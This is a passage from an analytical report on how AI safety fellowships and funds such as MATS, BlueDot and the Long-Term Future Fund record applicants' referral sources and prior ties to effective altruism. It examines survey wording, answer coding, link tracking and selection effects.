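A much higher figure comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that makes grants to people and projects, many of them in AI safety. It is not a fellowship and its applicants are asking for money for their own plans. In September 2023 someone at the fund took a brief look at how about 200 applicants said they had heard of it and gave these approximate shares:

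| Source | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| EA community (EA Forum, local groups, events and personal connections) | 50–60% |
| AI safety and EA programs, such as MATS and GovAI | 10–15% |
| Direct outreach by the fund | 5–10% |
| Recommendations from experienced members | 5–10% |
| LessWrong and 80,000 Hours | 5–10% |
| Career advising services | Under 5% |
| Previous applicants and grantees | Under 5% |
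| Online searches | Under 5% |

The first row seems to count EA channels narrowly, and its share appears to be two and a half to three times BlueDot's 20%. Much of that gap could come from differences in how the two organizations categorized answers. The fund counted personal connections as part of the EA community, while BlueDot counted friends it couldn't place as generic referrals. Adding all of BlueDot's generic referrals to its EA category would raise that category to 40% and shrink the gap from 30–40 percentage points to 10–20.

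The other rows don't match either. The fund combined LessWrong with 80,000 Hours but listed career advising separately, so anyone who heard of the fund from an 80,000 Hours adviser could be in either row. BlueDot combined the 80,000 Hours website with its advising and reported no share for LessWrong. Adding the fund's programs row and its combined LessWrong and 80,000 Hours row to the first row gives a wide count of roughly 65–85%, but this treats every AI safety program as EA.

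The fund described these applications as the "top" 200 or so, which could mean the highest rated or the first ones in a spreadsheet. If it meant the highest rated, the estimate leaves out most of the people the fund turned down.

The rest of the gap is not very surprising. People have to know that a small EA fund exists before they can ask it for a grant, and people in EA are the most likely to know. BlueDot was offering a free course to beginners and advertising it on LinkedIn. The fund's estimate is from September 2023 and BlueDot's figures are from March 2024, so a chart of both would show EA's share falling from over 50% to 20% in six months. That fall would reflect the switch from a grant fund to a course and the use of different categories.

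## Prior ties to the field, which referral answers do not show

Even if a program classified every channel correctly, it would learn only how each applicant heard of the fellowship. Someone who has gone to EA meetings for six years may see a MATS post on X and write "X" on the form. Someone else may hear about a fellowship at a local EA group's talk and never attend another EA event. A count of referral sources would class only the second applicant as part of EA.

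ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* describes an engineer who spent five years at Microsoft. He began doing research on nights and weekends in 2022, after reading the paper on GPT-3 (an OpenAI language model) and getting into EA. Another fellow became interested in AI safety through a student group at MIT. Either could have found ERA through a search engine and truthfully answered "Google" when asked how they heard of it.

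Sometimes the referral answer does name the organization that introduced the person to the field. In *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*, a project manager describes first seeing AI governance as a possible career in the 80,000 Hours book, and later finding the bootcamp on the 80,000 Hours job board. An analyst who saw only "80,000 Hours job board" would identify the right organization only by coincidence.

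### Four combinations of source and tie

An applicant may or may not have heard of a program through an EA channel, and may or may not have had an earlier tie to EA. That gives four combinations:

| How the applicant heard | Prior tie to EA | No prior tie to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Through an EA channel | A member of an EA group hears of the program at a meeting | A newcomer hears of it at the only EA talk they ever attend |
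| Another way | A longtime member sees a post on X | An engineer who has had no contact with EA sees the same post |

Whether a program now recruits independently of EA depends on how many of its applicants are like the engineer. The newcomer needed an EA event to find the program, and the longtime member, who did not, might never have cared about AI risk without EA.

Referral shares put only an upper limit on the number of applicants with no connection to effective altruism (EA). If 20 of 100 applicants heard of a program through EA, as many as 80 could have had no connection to EA, but all 80 could also have been members. If the program also knew that 50 of the 100 had a prior tie to EA, then between 30 and 50 applicants would have had neither an EA source nor an EA tie. The number is 50 if everyone who came through EA already had a tie, and 30 if none of them did.

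A change in EA's referral share can therefore be misleading. Suppose that in one year 40 of 100 applicants come through EA, all of them members, and another 10 members come through other channels. The next year the program posts more often on X, and of 100 applicants, 20 are members who come through EA and 30 are members who come through other channels. EA's referral share has halved, but in both years 50 applicants had no connection with the movement. EA's referral share could also stay at 20% while people who had never heard of EA replaced the members who used to come through other channels.

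In these examples, everyone either has a tie or doesn't. But a broad enough question would count both someone who went to one EA meeting in 2019 and someone who has given away a tenth of their income every year since. The many LessWrong users who called themselves "sorta" members of EA would also be hard to classify.

### What MATS asked its 2026 applicants

The most detailed published results on prior ties come from the application for MATS 10.0, the summer 2026 cohort. They appear in a set of 31 analyses of anonymized internal data on applicants and fellows, which MATS (2026) produced in May 2026 to help plan its autumn cohort. The set has no named author and reads like an internal planning document, with advice on which questions to keep.

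Applicants ticked the ways they had engaged with AI safety, such as a structured course or a research program, and wrote how long they had been involved. MATS tested whether these answers predicted who would make the ranked candidate list of at least one research stream (a mentor or group of mentors).

It reported the results as AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher on a measure than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every ranked applicant scored higher than every unranked one.

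| Measure | Applicants | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of engagement | 2,203 | 0.525 | 0.501–0.547 |
| Length of involvement | 1,235 | 0.597 | 0.549–0.646 |
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | 2,199 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.688 |

The number of kinds of engagement barely helped, and length of involvement helped somewhat more. Both measures are crude. Four courses would presumably count as one kind of engagement, while one course and one research program would count as two. A fault in the form also made the more detailed answers about particular courses and programs unreliable.

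The result for length of time leaves out 968 applicants, or 44% of the pool. Some presumably left the question blank. The analysis also discarded answers longer than 80 characters, because it extracted the figures automatically from phrases such as "2 years". People with complicated histories are probably the most likely to write long answers, so the 1,235 applicants it includes may not be typical.

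The AUC of 0.525 doesn't show that few applicants had ties to the field, or that ties don't matter. If every applicant had ticked exactly two boxes, the AUC would be 0.5, even though everyone had a tie. The share of applicants who ticked nothing would be more useful here, but MATS didn't publish it.

These items also measure ties to AI safety, not to EA. Someone who had spent ten years in EA working on malaria and only just turned to AI might tick none of them, while a machine learning researcher who disliked EA but had taken a safety course would tick at least one.

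The third measure in the table comes closer to measuring a shared outlook. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants with scores in the top fifth and 3.8% of those with scores in the bottom fifth. But an applicant could have learned to think about AI risk this way from EA friends, a BlueDot course or a few months of reading on their own.

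### Referees and repeat applicants

References are another sign of a tie, and perhaps a more demanding one, because someone in the field has to know the applicant well enough to vouch for them. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI system to sort referees into types and found that 250 applicants, or 11% of the pool, had at least one referee at an AI safety organization. Streams ranked 19.6% of these applicants, compared with 7.2% of the others.

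The true share with such a contact is probably higher than 11%. MATS collects references at its second application stage, and 412 people had no classified referee, many because MATS had already rejected them. Others may have known someone at a safety organization but chosen a professor as their referee. The referee categories also did not include EA, so someone who ran an EA group could be listed under "other industry" or "unknown".

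About a quarter of the applicants had applied to MATS before, which is a more obvious tie. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Of the 188 people ranked, 86 (46%) were returning applicants.

This matters for referral data because returning applicants must have heard of MATS at least one round earlier. If 30% of returning applicants and 10% of first-timers named an EA channel, the share for the whole pool would be about 15%. A program would have to report first-timers separately to show whether new applicants were hearing of it through different channels. MATS could do this, but it couldn't trace returning applicants to a particular year from this form alone, because applicants were asked only whether they had applied before.

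### How chains of programs hide the first contact

Ties also come from other fellowships. One dataset, apparently from 2025, covers 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among the 218 from MATS, 33 (15.1%) had done another fellowship before MATS and 15 (6.9%) had done one afterwards. At ERA, by contrast, 9.5% had done another fellowship before and 20.2% had done one afterwards, so ERA seems to supply applicants to other programs.

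The dataset's compiler read LinkedIn profiles by hand and found only people who had listed their fellowship there, an estimated third to a half of all alumni. People are also less likely to list a minor program once they have a more prestigious one to list. Both problems make the figures uncertain, and the second probably makes earlier fellowships look rarer than they were.

The counts are also slightly inconsistent, so the percentages are best treated as approximate. The totals for the nine fellowships add up to 665, which allows for only 18 repeat entries, but the dataset lists at least 43 direct moves between pairs of the nine.

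These chains can hide an applicant's EA ties in referral data. Suppose a student, Tomas, joins an EA group at university in 2021 and someone there tells him about SPAR. At SPAR he hears about ERA, and at ERA another fellow persuades him to apply to MATS. If he truthfully tells each program where he heard of it, SPAR records an EA group, ERA records SPAR, and MATS records ERA. If everyone in the field had followed this route, MATS's referral data would show no applicants from EA groups, even though all of them had started in one.

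Chains also hide first contacts outside EA. If Tomas had started with a YouTube video and had no interest in EA, his MATS application would still have named ERA. Chains make EA's role seem to shrink faster than it has only if more people than before arrive through earlier programs and an unusually large share of them began in EA.

The alumni figures suggest a rough limit on this effect for fellowships. If 15% of MATS applicants had done an earlier fellowship, all of them named it as their source, and all had started in EA, referral answers would understate EA's share by 15 percentage points. That could explain a fall from 40% to 25%, but not one to 10%. The 15% figure is for alumni, though, and applicants may differ.

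Courses and student groups add earlier steps to these chains, but the dataset is not designed to count them. Its compiler took the low share of fellows with an earlier fellowship as a sign that most come from outside the usual sequence of programs. That may be true of fellowships, but it doesn't show that most fellows are new to the field. Someone could take a BlueDot course, organize a student group for two years and enter MATS with no earlier fellowship on their profile.

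### Surveys that nearly ask about EA

The simplest way to find out how many fellows have ties to EA would be to ask them, but no program seems to have published the answer since 2023. Surveys of the wider field don't answer the question either, for reasons that vary by survey.

*ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (Woodside) reports on the 63 graduates of a summer course run by the Center for AI Safety, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 90% had previously had "some interaction with EA or AI safety". Because the question combined the two, the share with a tie to EA could be anything up to 90%. Many of the graduates may have had ties only to AI safety, since 66% had read a book on the subject and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. The figures exclude the 41 students who dropped out.

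In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent 54 AI safety experts a survey about EA's relationship with the field and received 19 replies. Most respondents thought engaging with EA generally improved people's safety work. Most also agreed that EA-branded organizations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. The published questions asked for respondents' opinions about EA but not whether they belonged to it. The organizers warned that they were less likely to know experts who thought EA made safety work worse.

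A companion survey went to people invited to a meeting of leading figures in EA, and 41 of 45 replied. They rated how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA, and the average was 5.7. They evidently thought the field drew too heavily on the movement in 2023, but the opinions of 41 insiders are weaker evidence than a count of how many people in the field had ties to EA.

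The largest attempt was a pair of surveys in 2024, one of about 125 alignment researchers and the other of about 250 people in EA who did not work on technical alignment. The organizers treated the groups as separate to compare them, but acknowledged that the communities overlapped. They asked both groups how involved they were in alignment, but their published results don't seem to include how many of the alignment researchers considered themselves part of EA. That share would probably be higher than in the field as a whole anyway, because the organizers recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

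MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The published results cover jobs, funding, publications and how the program helped, but not EA. Alumni chose whether to respond, and MATS warns that the survey overrepresents those who are engaged and successful. The application form would be a better place to ask about EA, since every applicant fills it in. MATS already uses it to ask about involvement in AI safety, and a separate question about EA would let MATS count how many applicants who heard of the program on X had been in the movement for years.

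## How question wording and coding change the answer

In the 2024 EA Survey, 15.8% of respondents said they had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours, and 59.2% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Respondents could give only one answer to the first question but any number to the second, where those who chose any factors chose 3.73 on average. As a share of all these choices, 80,000 Hours comes to about 16%, nearly the same as its share of first contacts.

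If one AI safety program reported EA's share as 16% and another reported it as 59%, readers would probably conclude that the two had recruited very different people. A program can also create a false trend in that share by changing its question wording, its list of answers or how it sorts them.

### "First heard" or "heard"

An applicant who reads "How did you first hear about us?" should name their earliest contact with the program. Without the word "first", some will name the earliest contact, some the latest, and some whatever they think the program wants to know. Daniels, Law and colleagues (2023) blur this difference in *Effectiveness of multimodal participant recruitment in SPARK*, a paper on how a large US autism study found its participants. They write that the study asked people how they first heard about it, but quote the question as "How did you hear about us?"

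Asking how applicants "first" heard of a program, rather than how they heard of it, raises EA's share if people tend to hear of a program through EA and see it elsewhere later. For example, someone who heard of MATS from an EA group in 2024 and applied in 2026 after seeing a post on X would answer "EA group" to the question with "first" and perhaps "X" to the one without it. The word lowers EA's share if people usually see a YouTube video about a program and then apply because a friend in an EA group persuades them. Given the early programs' ties to EA, "first" probably raises the share among people who have known of them for years, but no program seems to have published answers to both versions.

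Answers about first contact also change more slowly. Returning applicants, about a quarter of MATS's pool for summer 2026, can truthfully name the same first contact each time they apply. If MATS stopped recruiting through EA, it could still receive answers naming EA for several rounds.

Applicants may also misremember a first contact from years ago. The 2018 EA Survey asked when and how people had first heard of EA, and six of 2,473 respondents said they had heard of it through 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before 80,000 Hours existed. Six is a small number, but the analysts could spot these errors only because the dates were impossible. They could not have detected an error by someone who heard of EA from a blog in 2013 and later credited 80,000 Hours.

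Even a short delay before asking can change the answer. NutriNet-Santé, a French nutrition study, waited until a month after participants joined to ask how they had heard of it. *Participant Profiles According to Recruitment Source in a Large Web-Based Prospective Study* lists this delay as a limitation because participants could have come across several sources by then, including press coverage that appeared after they joined.

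### One answer or several

Many people hear of something in more than one way. *Challenges in recruiting and retaining adolescents with abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder* describes a treatment trial that let its 51 respondents name every source. They named 3.2 on average, and 82.4% named more than one. Personal referrals made up only 12.9% of all mentions (21 of 163), but if 21 different people made those mentions, 41% of respondents had a personal referral. People looking for treatment probably consult more sources than fellowship applicants do, but applicants can easily have two or three.

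In a hypothetical pool of 100 fellowship applicants, 10 heard of the program only from an EA group, 50 only from a post on X, and 40 from both. If the program allows several answers, 50% of applicants name EA, although EA accounts for only 36% of all mentions. If it allows one answer, EA's share could be from 10% to 50%, depending on which source the 40 choose.

BlueDot's figures for March 2024 appear to count each person once, because the four kinds of recommendation add up to exactly the 60% that Jones gives for all recommendations. If so, staff put anyone who mentioned both an EA group and 80,000 Hours into only one category, and Jones doesn't say how they chose which one.

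Programs that allow several answers can offer a list of boxes to tick or ask for a yes or no on each item. People choose more items in the yes-or-no format (Smyth, Christian and Dillman 2008), so more applicants would probably say yes to a separate question about EA than would tick an "EA" box in a long list. Some of the extra yeses would come from people who would have skimmed past the box, and others perhaps from people who say yes too readily. Pew Research Center (2019) compared the formats in a randomized experiment with 4,581 US adults, partly because earlier studies had left it unclear which was more accurate. If a program switched from boxes to yes-or-no questions, the share of applicants who report EA could rise without any change in recruitment.

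### Fixed lists and free text

One student program's form, *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, includes the question "How did you discover this program?" The options are email, digital poster, friend, Discord, class, tabling (a stall on campus), flyers and other. An applicant who saw the poster in an EA group's Discord chat could truthfully choose "digital poster" or "Discord". Because no option names EA, its share will be zero however many applicants came through it, unless some choose "other" and explain.

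A list that includes "EA community" has the opposite effect. Someone who would have typed "a friend" may see the option, remember that the friend is in EA, and choose it. With free text, applicants can name anything, but they will name EA only if they think of it and consider it worth mentioning.

The EA Survey combines the two approaches. In 2024, respondents chose one source from a list that included "Other" and "I don't remember", and those who chose "Other" could write in an answer. The analysts read all 170 written answers and moved 64 (38%) to a category already on the list. Without that check, the survey would have undercounted some listed sources. A program that reports its "Other" answers without checking them this way could undercount EA for the same reason.

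The survey has asked about first contact since 2014 but has added, dropped and merged options, so the analysts also put the answers into standard categories before comparing years. Changes to the options can still affect the results. In 2024 they added the EA Forum to the list of important factors, and the share choosing "the online EA community" dropped noticeably. The analysts think people who would previously have counted the forum as part of that community chose the new option instead.

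Generation Scotland, a large health study, had a similar problem. *Effectiveness and Costs of Participant Recruitment Strategies to a Web-Based Population Cohort* (Milbourn, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its recruitment from May 2022 to December 2023. In the final month, Generation Scotland removed "web search" from the list of ways participants could say they had heard of it, and added options such as "college or university" and "poster/billboard/flyer". Before then, anyone who had heard of it at a university had to choose something else.

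The researchers also used dates to catch mistakes. They accepted "TV" as a source only from people who signed up after the study's television advertisement began. AI safety programs could make the same check when an applicant names a video or podcast, if they know when it came out.

Free-text answers leave more decisions to the people who code them. In discussing their 2018 results, the EA Survey's organizers considered how to code the answer "Joe Rogan podcast". William MacAskill, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, had appeared on the podcast to promote his book *Doing Good Better*. The analysts could have coded the answer as the podcast, the book, MacAskill, 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism. If an applicant to an AI safety program gave the same answer, any of these codes except the podcast would count as an EA channel, at least under the wide count.

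In 2024 the survey's analysts classified 1,196 answers by whether EA outreach had played a part. They counted 31.2% as active outreach, such as advertisements and groups, and 24% as passive outreach, such as finding an article by someone in EA. The other 44.8% included people who had heard of EA from a friend. The analysts acknowledged that people in EA might reasonably regard telling their friends as outreach. Counting the same answers that way would have raised the outreach total above 55.2%.

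A faulty form can distort survey data more than a debatable category. On the MATS 10.0 application, ticking a kind of engagement with AI safety opened a panel asking for details. MATS found that the form had swapped two of these panels, so applicants who ticked "structured course" saw the panel for research programs, and vice versa. MATS considers the details unreliable except from applicants who ticked both boxes and so saw both panels. It doesn't say how many applicants ticked both.

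The fault didn't affect the original ticks or the answers on length of involvement, so MATS can still count how many applicants had taken some course. But it can't reliably tell which course, and the wide count of EA channels depends on that. A course run by an EA group and one taught by a computer science department would both count as "structured course". MATS advises anyone who needs the details to use only applicants who ticked both boxes. That avoids the fault, but the remaining applicants have more experience in the field than average and may also be more likely to have ties to EA.

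### Platforms and communities

Applicants who answer "EA Forum" name a community as well as a website, but those who answer "LinkedIn" may also have seen a post by a member of that community. When a list of answers includes both platforms and EA channels, applicants who could choose either reduce EA's share if they choose the platform.

When the EA Survey's 2018 results came out, one reader suggested removing "Facebook" and "search" from the list of places where people could have first heard of EA, because they were only ways of finding something else. Someone who chose Facebook had presumably seen a post by a friend or an organization, and the reader thought the survey should record which. The analyst who replied thought it plausible to remove both options, since few people chose them, but warned that many respondents remembered Facebook and not who had posted, so more of them would choose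 "Other" if Facebook were removed.

Research on news readers supports the analyst's warning. *I Saw the News on Facebook* (Kalogeropoulos and Newman, 2017) tracked which news stories a panel of British adults opened on their computers, then asked them 10 to 48 hours later how they had reached a story and which news organization had published it.

| How the reader reached the story | Remembered the route | Remembered the publisher |
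|---|---|---|
| Social media | 67% | 47% |
| Search engine | 57% | 37% |

Among people who came from another page on the publisher's own site, 81% remembered the publisher. *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, a journal article based on the same method, found that this advantage held after controlling for demographics and media habits. Some people name the platform as the source. Fortune (2017) describes a study that asked more than 2,000 US adults twice a day for a week where they had got their news. About 10% of those who had followed links answered "Facebook".

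Applicants probably remember a fellowship better than a news story, but may have to remember it for months instead of two days. If they behave like the news readers, more of them will remember seeing a post on X than will remember which EA organization posted it.

This error would probably be larger for newcomers than for people already in EA. Kalogeropoulos and Newman found that 47% of readers who reached a news story through social media remembered the publisher, but 80% did when the publisher was their main source of online news. By analogy, a regular reader of the EA Forum would recognize its name in a post, while an engineer who had never heard of it might remember only the platform. Suppose 100 applicants hear of a program through EA organizations' posts on X, and the same two rates apply. If all 100 are regulars, 80 could name the organization. If half are newcomers who remember at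 the 47% rate, about 64 could. EA's recorded share would fall even though every applicant came through an EA post.

### What applicants meant by "LinkedIn"

BlueDot is the only program that seems to have gone back to its applicants to ask what a platform name meant. In July 2024 it wrote to 125 people who had applied for its AI safety or biosecurity courses in the previous three months and had said only that they heard of the course from LinkedIn. Jones explains that each person could choose one answer, the one they thought most likely, and could say that they didn't remember. These were the results:

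| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| A post by someone other than BlueDot | 26 |
| An advert, or a post from BlueDot's own accounts | 15 |
| Another unpaid route | 5 |
| A job listing | 1 |
| Could not remember | 4 |
| No reply | 74 |
| **Total** | **125** |

The other unpaid routes included searching LinkedIn for AI safety and seeing the course on someone's profile. The job listing was BlueDot's advertisement for teaching staff.

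Jones concludes that BlueDot can attribute "at least 32%" of these applications to its paid advertising. That is 15 of the 47 people who gave a definite answer. Another 78 either didn't reply or couldn't remember. Depending on how many of those 78 came through an advert, the share of all 125 could be anywhere from 12% (15 people) to 74% (93 people).

Neither extreme is likely, but 32% is an estimate, not a minimum. It is right for the whole group only if about 25 of the 78 people who didn't reply also came through adverts. People who had seen a friend's post might have been more or less willing to reply than people who had clicked an advert. Even if the 47 who replied were a random sample of the 125, the estimate could easily be off by 10 percentage points in either direction.

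The advert option also included posts from the course's own LinkedIn accounts. Jones explains that almost all the activity on those accounts involved paid adverts, which people could have mistaken for ordinary posts. Grouping them was a sensible way to avoid confusing respondents, but some of the 15 may have seen an unpaid post, so the true share for paid advertising could be below even 12%.

The 26 people who saw someone else's post matter most to the question about EA, but BlueDot didn't ask who wrote the post. Anywhere from none to all 26 of them could have seen a post by someone in EA. Asking "Whose post was it?" would have narrowed that range, at least for the people who remembered.

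### When link tracking disagrees with the applicant

Programs can also record which link an applicant followed. This avoids relying on memory, but programs then need a rule for when the link and the applicant's answer disagree. BlueDot splits the credit, attributing 0.7 of the applicant to the advert. *Costs and Efficiency of Online and Offline Recruitment Methods* describes a Danish study in which a tracked click on an advertisement overrode the participant's answer. Daniels and colleagues explain that the US autism study automatically recorded anyone who joined through a clinic's link as having heard of it from a clinic.

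Suppose 100 applicants all click an advert, and 30 of them say they had already heard of the program from a friend in EA. The program would count 30 people from EA if it went by what applicants say, none under the Danish rule, and the equivalent of nine under BlueDot's rule, assuming the friend is credited with the remaining 0.3 of each of those 30 applicants.

Link tracking is likely to lower EA's measured share when applicants hear about a program from people in EA by word of mouth, because a conversation leaves no link to track. The effect should be smaller for the EA Forum or the 80,000 Hours job board, where a program can post a tagged link.

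Tracking also has errors that asking people can help correct. BlueDot Impact points out that someone may click an advert, remember the course and apply later through another link, so the application isn't traced to the advert. People also share tagged links. If a member of an EA group pasted a LinkedIn advert's link into the group's chat, everyone who followed it would appear to have come from LinkedIn. The platforms' own counts were worse, as Twitter's tracking of applications didn't work at all for BlueDot and LinkedIn's left out users in the European Economic Area.

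### Answers that might affect admission

Applicants have a reason to choose their answers carefully if they think reviewers will read them. In their 2023 *Application* for an AI governance workshop, HAIST and MAIA, AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT, asked "Have you previously engaged with effective altruism?" The question came between one about the applicant's experience with AI risk and one about why they wanted to attend, so applicants could reasonably assume it counted toward admission.

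An applicant who thought EA experience would help might mention a single EA talk from two years earlier. Another might leave out a year of EA meetings for fear of looking like a member of a movement, particularly when applying for policy work. Similarly, when asked how they heard of a program, someone who had heard of it from both a friend in EA and a flyer could name whichever seemed safer. If EA's reputation got worse between two rounds, the share of applicants naming it could fall even though the same kinds of people were applying through the same channels.

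BlueDot did more than most to remove this incentive. It promised in its LinkedIn follow-up that answers would not affect admission. Jones also writes that BlueDot doesn't consider referral sources when evaluating applicants, unless they mention one in their main answers. Applicants may not have known this when they filled in the form.

MATS used its questions about engagement with AI safety in selecting fellows, so applicants had a reason to tick every box they honestly could. The analysis of those answers recommends replacing the boxes with something that shows depth of involvement, such as a question about what the applicant has built, published or contributed. That would probably help MATS choose fellows, but it would be worse for measuring ties to EA or AI safety, because someone who had attended meetings for three years without producing anything might have nothing to write.

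### Questions that would separate the answers

A program could ask applicants three questions to learn most of what the published figures leave out. The last column shows how Hanna, the invented physics student who typed "a friend", might have answered.

| Question | What it records | Hanna's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you first come across concerns about the risks of advanced AI, and in about what year? | First contact | The 80,000 Hours podcast, 2023 |
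| What led you to apply now? If it was a person or a post, who was it, and what group or community do you associate them with? | Last prompt | A friend from my AI safety student group, who also helps run the local EA group |
| Before applying, had you ever (a) taken part in an EA group, event or course; (b) used the EA Forum; (c) used LessWrong; (d) used 80,000 Hours; (e) taken an AI safety course; (f) joined an AI safety student group; (g) done another AI safety fellowship? For each yes, when did you start? | Prior ties | Yes to (d), (e) and (f), all since 2023; no to the rest |

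The first two questions work best as free text, with "I don't remember" as an option. The third needs a yes or no for each item, so that a program can tell a "no" from a skipped item. All three should be optional, since the EA Survey's analysts worried that requiring written answers would put people off. The program should ask these questions after the applicant submits the form and promise that reviewers won't see the answers.

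It should also keep the wording the same from round to round and save the original text, so that an analyst can sort old and new answers by the same rules. With Hanna's full answers, the analyst could include her friend even in the narrow count of EA channels.

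## Who gets counted: outreach, self-selection and admission

MATS's chart of referral sources for summer 2023 came from a form that took about a minute to fill in. SERI MATS, as the program then called itself, offered the form to people who wanted updates and a reminder of the application deadline. Applying was a separate and much longer task. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, give the numbers for the later stages:

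| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Filled in the interest form by May 2023 | 381 |
| Applied | 461 |
| Accepted for the training phase | 69 |
| Took part in the research phase | 60 |
| Answered an optional survey about how they would otherwise have spent the summer | 17 |

If each of the 381 answers came from a different person, at least 80 applicants did not answer. The true number is probably much higher, since some of the people who answered presumably wanted updates but never applied.

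A referral share describes only the stage at which the program measured it. MATS could have calculated five different shares for EA that summer, one for each row, and all could have been correct. Nobody counted the people at the stage before the first row, who saw or heard about MATS and did nothing.

### Where programs advertise

Where a program advertises affects who hears about it. In 2023 MATS mostly used channels whose audiences already had some contact with EA or AI safety, such as the EA Forum and the 80,000 Hours job board, and had only just posted on Twitter. MATS would therefore have found many people with such contact in its data even if engineers elsewhere had been just as willing to apply.

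Outreach can change EA's share of applicants even when the response rate for each channel stays the same. Suppose a post on the EA Forum reaches 1,000 people and 5% apply, while a LinkedIn advertisement reaches 10,000 people and 0.5% apply. A program that uses both gets 50 applicants from each, so EA's share is 50%. If it uses only the forum, EA's share is 100%. If it uses both but doubles its LinkedIn audience at the same response rate, EA's share is 33%. The response rates are the same in all three cases, with forum readers ten times as likely to apply. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many people each channel reached, which none of the four published results seems to include.

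ARENA advertised its September 2025 round through "relatively narrow channels" because it looks for people who are likely to work on safety. The engineering skills it teaches are also useful for building more powerful AI.

When choosing among applicants for its spring and September 2025 rounds, ARENA again favored those who could show substantial engagement with technical AI safety. It chose 33 people from about 350 applications in spring and 31 from about 280 in September. ARENA thinks this preference may explain why the spring group had more people with or pursuing doctorates than the group before it.

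Programs don't fully control who hears about them, though. They can't decide whom their alumni talk to, and paying for a channel doesn't guarantee many participants. BlueDot bought LinkedIn ads for its March 2024 course but accepted so few people from them that Jones couldn't properly analyze how well the ads had worked.

A program may also want new kinds of applicants while still advertising in familiar places. In its autumn 2026 notice on the EA Forum, MATS says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers with no machine learning experience. MATS also advertises elsewhere, but the forum's readers were easier for it to reach than some other potential applicants.

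### Who decides to apply

MATS deliberately made itself less attractive to people who were mainly interested in an AI career. In 2023 it paid much less than its median scholar could have earned in an industry internship. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety, and MATS expected scholars to know about as much as someone who had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

Those requirements probably affected applicants from some sources more than others. A graduate of the course already had the expected knowledge, while an engineer who had just seen the Twitter post might have needed weeks of reading and might reasonably have decided to do something else. Rocket and colleagues accept that the difficult application discouraged some promising people, but they preferred this to admitting weak candidates because mentors had little time.

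ERA asked its 2023 applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. Someone whose friend had enjoyed the fellowship would have had more reason to finish such a long form than someone who had found the fellowship through a search engine.

Reminder emails may also affect who applies. More than half of ERA's applications arrived within three days of the deadline. If MATS's applicants applied equally late, some might not have applied without a reminder, and MATS's reminders went only to people who had already heard of the program and filled in its interest form.

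Some applicants will skip an optional question about how they heard of the program. Suppose 40 of 200 applicants came through EA. If 90% of them answer and 60% of the others do, the program gets 36 answers from the EA group and 96 from everyone else. It would report EA's share as 27%, although the true share is 20%. If people who came through EA skipped the question more often than others, the reported share would be too low. A program can't tell from the answers alone which has happened, but it can at least publish the number of blanks.

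### Who gets in

The clearest evidence that admission changes the mix comes from BlueDot's March 2024 course, for which Jones gives acceptance rates by source:

| Source | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| Rational Animations | 15% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% |

If 100 people had applied to BlueDot through 80,000 Hours and another 100 through LinkedIn advertisements, it would have accepted 58 of the first group and 14 of the second. 80,000 Hours would then have accounted for half of the applicants but 81% of those accepted.

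A third of the participants from LinkedIn advertisements dropped out of the course, compared with 17% of all participants. If people from 80,000 Hours dropped out at the average rate, the gap would have widened to about five to one, with 48 finishing from 80,000 Hours and nine from LinkedIn. Jones warns that the LinkedIn figures rest on few participants, so these ratios are rough.

BlueDot's staff generally ignored referral sources, so they did not deliberately favor applicants from 80,000 Hours or LessWrong. They based their decisions mostly on answers to three open questions. Sharing BlueDot's framing of AI safety would have helped with these, and Jones suggests that applicants from those two sources did share it. Someone who had spent a month reading career advice from 80,000 Hours would also have had practice explaining how they could have an impact.

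These applicants may also have been better suited to the course. Among participants, 30% of those from LessWrong and 16% of those from 80,000 Hours submitted a high-quality project, compared with 14% of all those with BlueDot's top application rating and 12% of the others. The last two figures are so close that the rating evidently did little to predict good projects. Jones also checked a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. Some of the gap in acceptance rates could therefore reflect familiarity with the way people in the field talk rather than ability.

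Something similar happened in 2026 at the Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, which received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob, who reviewed them, writes that the organizers interviewed nearly everyone who could clearly explain the field's priorities, and that most of the unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed those priorities. Jacob recommends learning them from LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours podcast and the scenarios of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop. Applicants who had come from one of those sources would have had an advantage. But the organizers didn't want applicants simply to repeat what they had read, and Jacob was unimpressed by people who seemed to be guessing at the "correct" answers.

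The four-to-one ratio compares sources near the two ends of BlueDot's range, and the overall effect was smaller. Recommendations accounted for about 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants, so applicants who came through a recommendation were about 1.4 times as likely to get in as other applicants. The recommendation category includes both 80,000 Hours and Rational Animations, which had very different acceptance rates.

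The difference in acceptance rates also makes it risky to infer how applicants heard of a program from how accepted participants did. EA accounted for 20% of the people BlueDot accepted. If BlueDot accepted EA applicants at the 80,000 Hours rate of 58%, and accepted a hypothetical 30% of applicants overall, EA's share of applications would have been about 10%.

#### Why ERA's result looks different

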